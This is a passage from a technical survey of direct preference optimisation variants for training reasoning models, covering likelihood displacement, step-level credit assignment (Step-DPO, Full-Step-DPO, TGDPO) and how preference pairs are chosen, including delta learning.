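$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)\big)-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

They sampled 30 solutions from Llama 2 70B Chat for each training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They paired correct solutions with wrong ones, trained with α = 1 and β = 0.1, and repeated the process with the new model. The first five rows of the table show results for the starting model and for one round of each kind of training.

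| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, four rounds | 81.6% |

The chosen solutions became less probable under plain DPO and more probable with the added term. Running SFT first did not help, so the term has to be applied during preference training. The same method raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH, a harder set of problems. These solutions were short chains of thought, much shorter than modern reasoning traces.

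The condition for the chosen response to rise shows how the term works, and how length changes it. Yuan and colleagues generalise the condition to losses that weight the two gradients differently. If the weights are $d_w$ and $d_l$, the chosen response rises when

$$g_w\cdot g_l<\frac{d_w}{d_l}\,\|g_w\|^2$$

In DPO the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is 1. The likelihood term raises it to $1+\alpha/(\beta\,|y_w|\,\sigma(-m))$. With the settings of Pang and colleagues, the ratio at the start of training is 1.1 for a chosen response of 200 tokens and 1.005 for one of 4,000, so the term offers little protection on long traces early in training. Once a pair saturates, however, the likelihood term is nearly all that remains of the loss. With length-normalised DPO at β = 5, both parts of the loss shrink with length in the same way, so at the start the term makes the push on the chosen response 1.4 times as strong,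 whatever its length.

It is therefore important to check whether an implementation divides the term by length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the method for reasoning, but its formula leaves out the division. With both parts weighted equally and β = 0.1, that version would at first push each token in the chosen trace 21 times as hard as DPO alone does, so it would be mostly SFT.

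The drawback of the likelihood term is that it trains the model more strongly to produce every token of the chosen trace, including any mistakes that the trace later corrects.

### DPOP and anchored preference optimisation

DPOP penalises the chosen response only when it has become less probable than under the reference model. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)-\lambda\max(0,-\ell_w)\big)$$

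While DPOP's penalty is active, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is $1+\lambda/\beta$, which does not shrink as traces get longer. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on Reddit summaries, the chosen log-likelihood rose steadily with DPOP and fell with DPO.

A drawback of DPOP is that it also penalises harmless falls in the chosen trace's probability, and these can be large on long traces. If each token in a 4,000-token chosen trace loses 0.001 nats of log-probability, the trace loses 4 nats, and at λ = 1 the penalty reduces the margin by 4. The pair then keeps a high weight until training reverses the fall, even though each token's probability fell by only about 0.1%.

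Anchored preference optimisation (APO) gives each response its own target direction. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) offers two losses, which *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) writes out in full:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(\beta\ell_w)+\sigma(\beta\ell_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}}=\sigma(\beta\ell_w)-\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)\big)$$

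APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits pairs whose chosen response is better than what the model writes. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers that of the rejected response more. It suits a model that already writes better responses than the chosen one. To pick between them, the user has to know whether the model's responses are better than the chosen ones, and this may change during training.

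APO-zero doesn't remove entanglement. At the first step, its gradient is exactly half of DPO's, so it gives no protection. Protection develops as the responses separate. For example, if $\beta\ell_w$ is −0.5 and $\beta\ell_l$ is −2, APO-zero pushes the chosen response up 2.2 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down. But, as with KTO, a chosen trace that has become much less probable gets almost no push back up. SmolLM3's developers used APO on long traces, so it is workable there, but their use of it doesn't show how much displacement it prevents.

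### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) weaken the rejected term instead. Their *DPO-Shift* multiplies its log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Shift}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w-f\,\ell_l)\big)$$

The ratio $d_w/d_l$ becomes $1/f$. Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with one step of DPO, the average chosen log-likelihood changes by $1-f$ times a term with the same sign as $g_w\cdot g_l$. For Llama 3 8B after SFT, this product was positive in 71.4% of test pairs, so a smaller $f$ raises the chosen log-likelihood on average. The same theorem shows that a smaller $f$ also reduces the margin between the chosen and rejected responses.

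Both effects appeared in experiments on chat data. With $f$ = 0.95, the trained model's perplexity on chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. These figures correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.22 and 0.05. Scores on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, improved much less:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
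| DPO-Shift, $f$ = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |

A fixed $f$ also has a stronger effect on long traces. Suppose the chosen trace has lost 40 nats of log-probability and the rejected one 42. At β = 0.1, DPO has a margin of +0.2, but with $f$ = 0.95 the margin is −0.01, so the pair counts as misranked. The discount penalises any fall that the two traces share, and that fall grows with length. The derivation of DPO also no longer holds, because $Z(x)$ cancels only when both rewards have the same coefficient.

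### SquaredPO

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace displacement to the KL penalty in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They show that minimising the DPO loss also solves a different problem, in which the penalty applies only to the responses in the dataset. The KL penalty on a response is proportional to $t\log t$, where $t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and is lowest at $t=1/e$. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best solution to this problem cuts every response in the dataset to 37% or less of its probability under the reference model.

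They replace $t\log t$ with $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t=1$, where the probability hasn't changed. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SquaredPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta e^{-\ell_w}\ell_w-\beta e^{-\ell_l}\ell_l\big)$$

so each response has its own β, which grows as the response becomes less probable. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare its outputs with those of the starting model. The win rates were:

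| Epochs | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Chosen summaries still lost probability with SquaredPO, but less than with DPO. Of the summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability through all four epochs with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. In a second test, with a small Qwen model and chat data, the figures were 35.6% with DPO and 1.6% with SquaredPO.

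SquaredPO is stable but improved little on the starting model, and its formula may explain why. The function $\ell e^{-\ell}$ peaks at $\ell=1$, so the loss starts to push a chosen response back down once it has gained 1 nat. At the paper's β of 0.01, a pair's weight also falls to about 0.1 when the rejected response has lost 4 nats and the chosen one has not moved. For a chosen trace of 4,000 tokens and a rejected trace of 12,000, both limits are about 0.0003 nats per token. Dividing β by 10,000 would raise the second limit only to about 12 nats.

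SquaredPO would therefore barely train a model on long traces. Averaging the log-ratios over tokens would solve this, but $e^{-\ell}$ would then be so close to 1 that the loss would be almost the same as that of length-normalised DPO. Pipano and colleagues capped the exponent at 50 to avoid numerical overflow. Sums over long traces could reach that cap much more often than sums over the short summaries they used.

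### Changing the pairs or the update

Removing pairs whose two responses are very similar avoids the need for a new loss. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, measured by length-normalised CHES score, prevented this drop. Adding an SFT term also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. This filtering discarded 95% of the data, though results were similar when they kept up to 15%.

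Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to use such pairs in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update. This tests directly for the desired outcome, but requires computing new likelihoods for every random change. The paper reports better win rates than existing direct methods in experiments on several model families.

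### When a fall does no harm

DPO's push against rejected responses can be expected to lower the chosen likelihood somewhat, but it also contributes to DPO's gains. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, plain DPO raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8% while the chosen solutions became less probable. SFT on correct solutions made the wrong ones more probable too and reached 65.2%, compared with 73.1% for a loss that used both correct and wrong solutions. In DPO-Shift, weakening the push too far gave worse results than DPO on both models. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign in general instruction tuning, because DPO has worked well there.

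There is also a mathematical reason to expect a fall, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\ell(y)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0$$

If the chosen responses are typical of the reference model, as they may be after SFT on those same responses, any change to the model must lower their average log-probability. This need not hold for the chosen responses when the pairs are right and wrong samples from the model. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and training raises this to 80% by making all correct traces more probable in equal proportion and all wrong traces less probable in equal proportion. Each correct trace gains 0.47 nats of log-probability and each wrong one loses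 0.92. The average change across the original samples is negative, as the formula requires, even though the chosen traces, which are the correct ones, become more probable.

The KL divergence adds up over tokens, so the expected fall in a trace's log-probability grows with its length. An average fall of 0.001 nats per token makes a 12,000-token trace about 160,000 times less probable, although the model has hardly changed. A fall in the total log-probability of a long trace is therefore weak evidence of harm. The average fall per token is easier to interpret, and accuracy on new samples shows whether the probability moved to other correct traces or to wrong ones.

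The amount of training also matters. In Pipano and colleagues' experiment, DPO did slightly better than SquaredPO after one epoch, and its win rate collapsed only with further passes over the same pairs. Olmo 3's single pass at a very low learning rate is much closer to the one-epoch case.

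## How can training target the step where the reasoning went wrong?

DPO applies a single weight to every token in a rejected trace, so it penalises good steps as heavily as bad ones. Suppose a rejected trace has 100 steps of 80 tokens each, and the first error is at step 61. Of the 8,000 penalised tokens, 4,800 are in the sound steps before the error, 80 are in the step that contains it, and 3,120 come after it. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a long sequence contributed to its success or failure.

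With enough pairs, training on whole traces partly targets the faulty step. Sound steps occur in both chosen and rejected traces, so the updates that raise and lower their probability tend to cancel, while a typical error occurs mostly in rejected traces, so the updates mostly lower its probability. But the updates that cancel on average still add noise. If only one step in a 100-step trace affects the outcome, and the steps' gradients are independent and similar in size, training on whole traces needs roughly 100 times as many pairs as training on that step alone.

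### Pairs with a shared opening

One way to protect the 60 sound steps is to put them in both responses. Their log-ratios then cancel exactly, as they did for "It is" in the 7 × 8 example, so the pair trains only what comes after step 60. If both responses also stop after step 61, the comparison involves 80 tokens per response instead of 8,000.

Shorter comparisons also saturate much later. At β = 0.1, the change of 0.01 nats per token that gave two long traces a margin of 16 gives two 80-token steps a margin of only 0.16 and a weight of 0.46. Training on single steps can therefore use the original summed loss with an ordinary β, although responses this similar may be more prone to likelihood displacement.

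### Does DPO already give each token its own reward?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that DPO can assign credit without any step labels. They treat writing as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the text so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and each token can earn a reward $R(s_t,a_t)$. The Bradley–Terry model then compares the two responses' total rewards. For the optimal model,

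$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=R(s_t,a_t)+U(s_{t+1})-U(s_t)$$

where $U(s)$ is again the expected value from state $s$ onwards, after the KL penalty. When we add this up over a response, the intermediate values cancel. What remains is the total reward minus $U(x)$, which is the same for both responses, so the loss is still the ordinary DPO loss. But each token's log-ratio now measures how much that token improved or worsened the expected outcome, which reinforcement learning calls its advantage.

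In the 100-step trace, suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 1. The reference model has a 60% chance of a right answer throughout the first 60 steps and a 10% chance after the error at step 61. With success probability $p$, the value is $U=\log(1-p+p\,e)$, which falls from 0.71 to 0.16 at the error. Credit assignment at the optimum is almost ideal, since the log-ratios sum to zero over the sound steps, equal −0.55 at the error step, and sum to −0.16 over the remaining 39 steps.

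The result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses start from the same prompt and finish, and that each new state is the old text plus the chosen token. Traces cut off at a length limit violate the second assumption, and tools with random outputs violate the third.

A larger problem is that training on finite data may not reach the optimum that the result describes. Preferences between all possible responses would determine every token's log-ratio, but one pair constrains only a sum. If a rejected trace of 8,000 tokens should have a total log-ratio of −20, the loss is the same whether the error gets all −20 or each token gets −0.0025. Other traces that pass through the same 60 steps could distinguish these cases, but independently sampled traces almost never do so, and the model has to generalise from similar steps in other problems. Rafailov and colleagues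 acknowledge that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

Their test of credit assignment was qualitative. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, then altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The trained model's token rewards changed mainly at the false details. Finding an obvious falsehood in a short summary is much easier than finding a faulty deduction thousands of tokens before the answer.

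### Correcting the first wrong step

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, build pairs that share every step before the first error:

1. The model solves problems with known answers. The prompt ends in "Step 1:", so the model numbers its steps. Solutions with wrong answers go on to the next stage.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks the steps in order and stops at the first wrong one, which becomes the rejected step $z_l$.
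3. The model writes several new continuations from the correct steps $c$ before the error. The first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen step $z_w$, unless a further check finds that this step is wrong.

The loss is ordinary DPO with the earlier steps as context:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\ell(z_w\mid c)-\ell(z_l\mid c)\big)\Big)$$

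In one example, the model has to solve $x+4609\equiv 2104 \pmod{12}$ for the least positive $x$. It correctly reaches −2505 in three steps. In the fourth, it adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15, which leads to the wrong answer, 6. The preferred fourth step divides −2505 by 12, finds a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to get 3. Whole-solution DPO would also have lowered the probability of the three correct steps.

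These experiments are now dated, since they used 2024 models and solutions of perhaps half a dozen steps. With about 10,000 pairs, Step-DPO raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 54.8% to 55.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and from 61.7% to 64.7% for a 72-billion-parameter one. In a direct comparison with 5,000 pairs, the smaller model reached 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO, while the larger one reached 62.5% with DPO and 64.1% with Step-DPO. Each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the smaller model's gains are hard to distinguish from chance.

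When GPT-4 wrote the corrections, the smaller model reached 55.1%, 0.7 points lower than when the model wrote them itself. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to the low probability that the model gives to another writer's text, but such a small gap is weak evidence that the source of the corrections matters.

### Weighting every step

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO ignores every step but one and needs GPT-4 or people to find the errors. Their method keeps whole solutions and gives each step $z_i$ its own weight in the gradient:

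$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i^w\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_i^w\mid x,z_{<i}^w)-\sum_i\alpha_i^l\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_i^l\mid x,z_{<i}^l)\Big)\Big]$$

The weight on step $i$ is proportional to $e^{\gamma q_i}$ in the chosen solution and $e^{-\gamma q_i}$ in the rejected one, and the weights in each solution sum to one. The score $q_i$, between 0 and 1, comes from a process reward model, a network that estimates whether a step is right.

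To train that network, Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem and labelled every step by whether the solution's final answer was correct. This would mislabel all 60 sound steps in the 100-step trace. The network has to average out such mistakes over many solutions, much as DPO does. In their tests, though, labels that took more work to produce changed accuracy by only about one point.

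The table shows accuracy on MATH for the four models they trained, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3 | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2 | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Full-Step-DPO did best on all four. The Qwen2 model collapsed under DPO here, but in the Step-DPO experiments DPO slightly improved the same fine-tuned model. The collapse therefore probably depends on the preference pairs and settings, rather than on whole-solution training in general.

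The step weights also differ only modestly. At the paper's γ of 0.5, the worst step gets at most 1.65 times the weight of the best. If the 60 sound steps of the long trace score 1 and the other 40 score 0, the sound steps' share of the downward push falls only from 60% to 48%. Some of the gain may come from normalising each solution by its number of steps, which happens because the weights sum to one. However, accuracy fell when γ was too low or too high, so the scores seem to contribute something.

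### Pairs from search trees

Tree search compares alternatives at every step, including steps where nothing has gone wrong. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), the model proposes several next steps, and the search explores their continuations, focusing on the more promising branches. Each candidate step gets a Q value, which estimates how good the outcomes after it are. Steps with higher Q values are used as the chosen steps in preference pairs, and a tree of depth $T$ yields $T$ pairs.

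Several other methods from 2024 build on this idea. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, by Chen, Liao and colleagues, also uses tree search to label steps automatically. *CPL* argues that first-error pairs explore too few of the possible traces, and adds estimated advantages to the DPO loss to help the model learn the critical steps. *TPO* ranks many branches at once instead of comparing two.

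*GPO* (2025) provides a theoretical basis. Suppose the reference model writes the shared opening and both next steps, and the step with the higher advantage is the chosen one. The paper proves that minimising the per-step DPO loss then has the same solution as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\sum_i\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\,\exp\big(A(y_i)/\beta\big)\Big]$$

where $A(y_i)$ is the advantage of step $y_i$. This is imitation of the reference model's own steps, with exponentially more weight on the better ones. In experiments, GPO's version of DPO scored 1.1 to 6.7 points higher than plain DPO.

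The advantage in this theorem depends on how the reference model would finish the solution. A clever step gets a low value if the reference model cannot finish the solution from it, so the trees need rebuilding as the model improves. The estimates are also noisy. If two candidate steps lead to a right answer 60% and 50% of the time, and we sample eight continuations from each, the worse step scores higher 25% of the time and the two tie 18% of the time.

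### Token weights from an earlier DPO model

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, weight individual tokens and need no step labels. They first train a model with ordinary DPO and record each token's implicit reward $\hat r_t$, which is β times its log-ratio. They then train again from the start, multiplying each token's log-ratio in the margin by $1+\alpha\hat r_t$ in the chosen response and $1-\alpha\hat r_t$ in the rejected one. In a rejected response, the second run therefore pushes down harder on tokens that the first run made less likely, and less hard on tokens that it made more likely.

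When the weights are unequal, the partition functions no longer cancel. Zhu and colleagues drop these functions because they do not depend on the model being trained. Dropping them changes the weight of each pair's gradient but not its direction, so the method no longer corresponds exactly to the KL-regularised problem.

TGDPO was tested only on chat. On three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, it beat DPO by 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 2.2 to 4.3 on Arena-Hard. When training continued until the loss converged, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.9 on Arena-Hard with DPO and 34.3 with TGDPO.

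The weights might have very little effect on long traces. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a token's log-probability has to change by 2 nats to change its weight by 10%. If the first model has changed most tokens' log-probabilities by only thousandths of a nat, nearly every weight is close to one. The method also inherits the first model's credit assignment, including any penalties on sound steps.

### When no single step is wrong

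A solution can also fail because the approach was a poor choice, even if each step is valid. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) try to separate choosing an approach from carrying it out. They prompt a model to solve each of 450 problems in eight ways, such as working backwards or using algebra. A 7-billion-parameter judge model scores every solution between 0 and 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence.

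Training has two phases. The first uses 3,150 pairs, each comparing the best approach to a problem with one of the seven others. The second is meant to improve execution, so the model repairs its weak solutions without changing the approach. But only 691 of the second phase's 2,680 pairs include a repaired solution. The rest compare two original solutions. The model wrote one original solution per approach, so these pairs also compare different approaches.

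The table gives accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The Step-DPO runs used automatic step labels.

| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| Step-DPO | 66.8 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| Continuous-Utility DPO | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Both | 71.9 | 51.2 | 46.3 |

Each test set has only 150 problems, so a single score has a sampling error of about 4 points. But Continuous-Utility DPO also beat Step-DPO on all three sets for each of the other six models, so chance is a less likely explanation. Combining the two methods worked best, which fits the idea that they correct different kinds of failure.

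The "continuous" part of the method is less well supported. Mohsin and colleagues prove that the margin converges to the difference between the two scores, but their proof requires labels that follow Bradley–Terry probabilities. Under that model, a solution that scores 0.3 higher should win only 57% of the time, but in their pairs it always wins, so larger margins keep lowering the loss. The gains may therefore come mostly from choosing the pairs carefully.

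### Training to solve and training to check

A thinking trace contains checks as well as steps towards the answer, and preference training can affect the two differently. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs from 2,000 grade-school word problems. The forward version learned to prefer correct solutions to wrong ones, while the backward version learned to prefer accurate verdicts on a proposed answer. Each model then solved test problems and checked its own answers.

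| Measure | Before | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 83.1% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Wrong answers that the model rejected | 67.8% | 44.7% | 46.3% |
| Right answers that the model rejected | 13.4% | 10.2% | 4.3% |

Both kinds of training made the models less likely to admit their errors. The samples are small. The second row corresponds to 40 of 59 errors before training, 21 of 47 after forward training and 19 of 41 after backward training. Forward training may also have removed the errors that were easiest to spot. But even if the original model had caught all 12 of the errors that forward training removed, the rate would have fallen only to about 60%.

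Backward training made the model accept more correct and incorrect answers alike, so it seems to have become more lenient, with little change in its ability to tell them apart. If these results carry over to long traces, better solution steps could come with weaker self-checking. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that systems that rely on self-checking may need extra training for it.

### What counts as an error in a thinking trace?

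Step-DPO relies on numbered steps, but a thinking trace has no clear boundaries between its steps. Line breaks and words such as "wait" mark them roughly. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) instead uses DeepSeek-V3 to split traces from DeepSeek-R1 into steps and write a short description of each. One part of the system then learns to write the descriptions, and another learns to write the detailed contents. Step-DPO trains both with regularly refreshed data. The choice of boundaries affects the loss, because comparing a 40-token step with a 400-token digression brings back length bias.

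An error may also do little or no harm. Suppose the model adding up the primes below 20 has a 60% chance of a right answer before it counts 9 as a prime, and a 55% chance afterwards, because it usually catches such mistakes. This time it checks its total of 86, wrongly confirms it, and the chance falls to 5%. The failed check caused most of the drop, but the first-error rule would stop at the 9.

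For thinking traces, it therefore seems better to define a bad step by how much it lowers the chance of success. This definition also avoids penalising useful exploration. Trying a conjecture that turns out to be false can be a good move, but a judge that labels each statement true or false would mark it as an error, and training would then discourage the model from trying such conjectures. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes both approaches. One project used a language model to judge each step of long traces for step-wise DPO. Another, CausalFlow, intervenes on steps of an agent's failed attempt to find those that caused the failure, then pairs them with validated corrections.

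Shared openings can also teach a model to recover from errors. The opening can contain a mistake that the chosen response goes on to correct and the rejected response leaves uncorrected. The mistake's log-ratio is the same in both responses and cancels, so training rewards the correction without making the mistake more probable.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) divides a trace into solution steps, error-detection steps and corrected steps, which makes recovery from errors explicit. The method trains the model on step-level preferences first and then on self-correction, based on the hypothesis that a model that writes better steps will also write better corrections.

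*SteadyThought* (2026) addresses a different fault, in which a model abandons a promising idea too early. It finds a promising thought in the trace and compares continuations from that shared opening, to teach the model to stay with the idea. These continuations can run to thousands of tokens, so saturation and length bias can return. The model could also learn to persist with ideas that only look promising.

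### The cost of labelling steps

A judge needs to read a trace only once, which takes little compute, but it may mistake exploration for error. Estimating the chance of success from each step takes far more compute because it requires sampling completions. Mohsin and colleagues used eight completions per step to label data for their Step-DPO runs. For a trace of 100 steps with 80 tokens each, the remaining text averages about 4,000 tokens, so eight completions from every step come to about 3.2 million tokens, or 400 times the length of the trace.

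With $N$ completions per step, $M$ solutions of $K$ steps each require $MNK$ completions. Xu and colleagues avoided these completions by labelling steps from the final answer, and their data took 8.5 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

Binary search is a possible compromise. It samples eight completions from the middle of the trace, moves to the later half if most succeed or the earlier half if most fail, and repeats. With an error at step 61, this takes about seven rounds and 180,000 tokens. It works only if the chance of success falls once and stays low, but a thinking trace can recover from one error and then fail because of another.

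## What makes a useful pair of reasoning traces?

Whichever tokens the loss covers, direct preference optimisation requires choosing two traces to compare. Experiments since 2025 suggest that the chosen trace can be mediocre as long as the rejected one is clearly worse. They also suggest that the model can learn unintended differences between the two traces.

### Three ways to make a pair

If a problem has a known answer, the model being trained can write both traces. It attempts the problem several times, and a program checks the answers. A correct attempt becomes the chosen response, and a wrong one becomes the rejected response. This works best on problems of medium difficulty. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, eight attempts include at least one success and one failure with probability $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$. This probability is 99% at $p=0.5$, 34% at $p=0.95$ and 8% at $p=0.99$,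 so a strong model produces few pairs from easy problems.

Open-ended prompts have no correct answer to check against, so a reward model or a language model acting as a judge scores several responses. The best response and a worse one form a pair. The labels then reflect the judge's biases, including any bias towards long answers. Good judged pairs also need responses from a varied pool of models. Ettinger and colleagues found such a pool hard to assemble for thinking traces because few models with open traces were available.

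The simplest method uses no checker or judge. A strong model and a weak model each write one response to the prompt, and the strong model's response counts as the better one. Some of these labels will be wrong, since the weak model sometimes writes the better response.

### Delta learning

The strong model in such a pair may be no better than the model being trained (the student). In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that the gap in quality between two responses can improve a student even if neither response is as good as what the student already writes. For the hypothesis to hold, imitating the chosen responses must hurt the student or fail to help it, while preference training on the pairs must make its responses better than the chosen ones.

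In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average, and they trained it on responses with only two or three.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
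| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT pushed the model towards using three headings. DPO then trained it to favour more headings, and it ended up making nearly every word a heading. The pairs favoured more headings without setting a limit. Training without a limit is useful when the pairs favour better reasoning, but harmful when they favour a quirk of formatting.

Real differences in quality had smaller effects. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so no chosen response was better than what it could already write. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the same chosen responses lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but since reversing the labels lowered the score, it is less likely that just any DPO training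 would have produced the gain.

In their largest test, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data for Tülu 3. Large models had written the original responses to 271,000 prompts, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the student, an 8-billion-parameter model after SFT, but used pairs from small models. Model scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

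| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Student's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

Model size was a good substitute for the judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

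Geng and colleagues tested how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses needs to be. They made 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o score a sample of the responses from 1 to 5. The student's gains grew with the average gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses also mattered, but only until it reached the student's own level. With SFT, however, results kept improving as the responses got better.

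Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. During training on these datasets, the log-likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses both fell, as in likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when even the rejected response is much better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

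### Why a gap can teach

If two weak models make many of the same mistakes, subtracting one model's influence from the other's removes much of what they share. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier, in which each model is a direction in a $d$-dimensional space and labels a point by which side of a plane it lies on. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one.

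Let $u_0$, $u_c$ and $u_r$ be the directions of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher, each with length one. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, to

$$u_0+\lambda\,(u_c-u_r)$$

where $\lambda$ grows as training continues. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a model's direction and the true one, and let $e$ be the part of its direction perpendicular to the true one, which represents its errors. The student improves at first if

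$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\;e_0\cdot(e_c-e_r)$$

The left side is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are poor. The right side is large only if the student's errors resemble the better teacher's more than the worse teacher's. In a space with many dimensions, random errors are almost perpendicular, so the right side is usually close to zero. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student has 80% accuracy and the teachers have 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

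However, the improvement can be tiny. If the errors of all three models are perpendicular to one another, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%, then falls towards 57% as training continues. If the two teachers' errors point in the same direction, they mostly cancel in the subtraction and the peak is 87.4%. These results favour taking both responses from one model family and stopping training early.

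The proof leaves out the logistic function and the reference model. Its assumption that errors are random is probably optimistic, because language models learn from much the same text, so a student may well share errors with the stronger teacher.

### The Olmo 3 pairs

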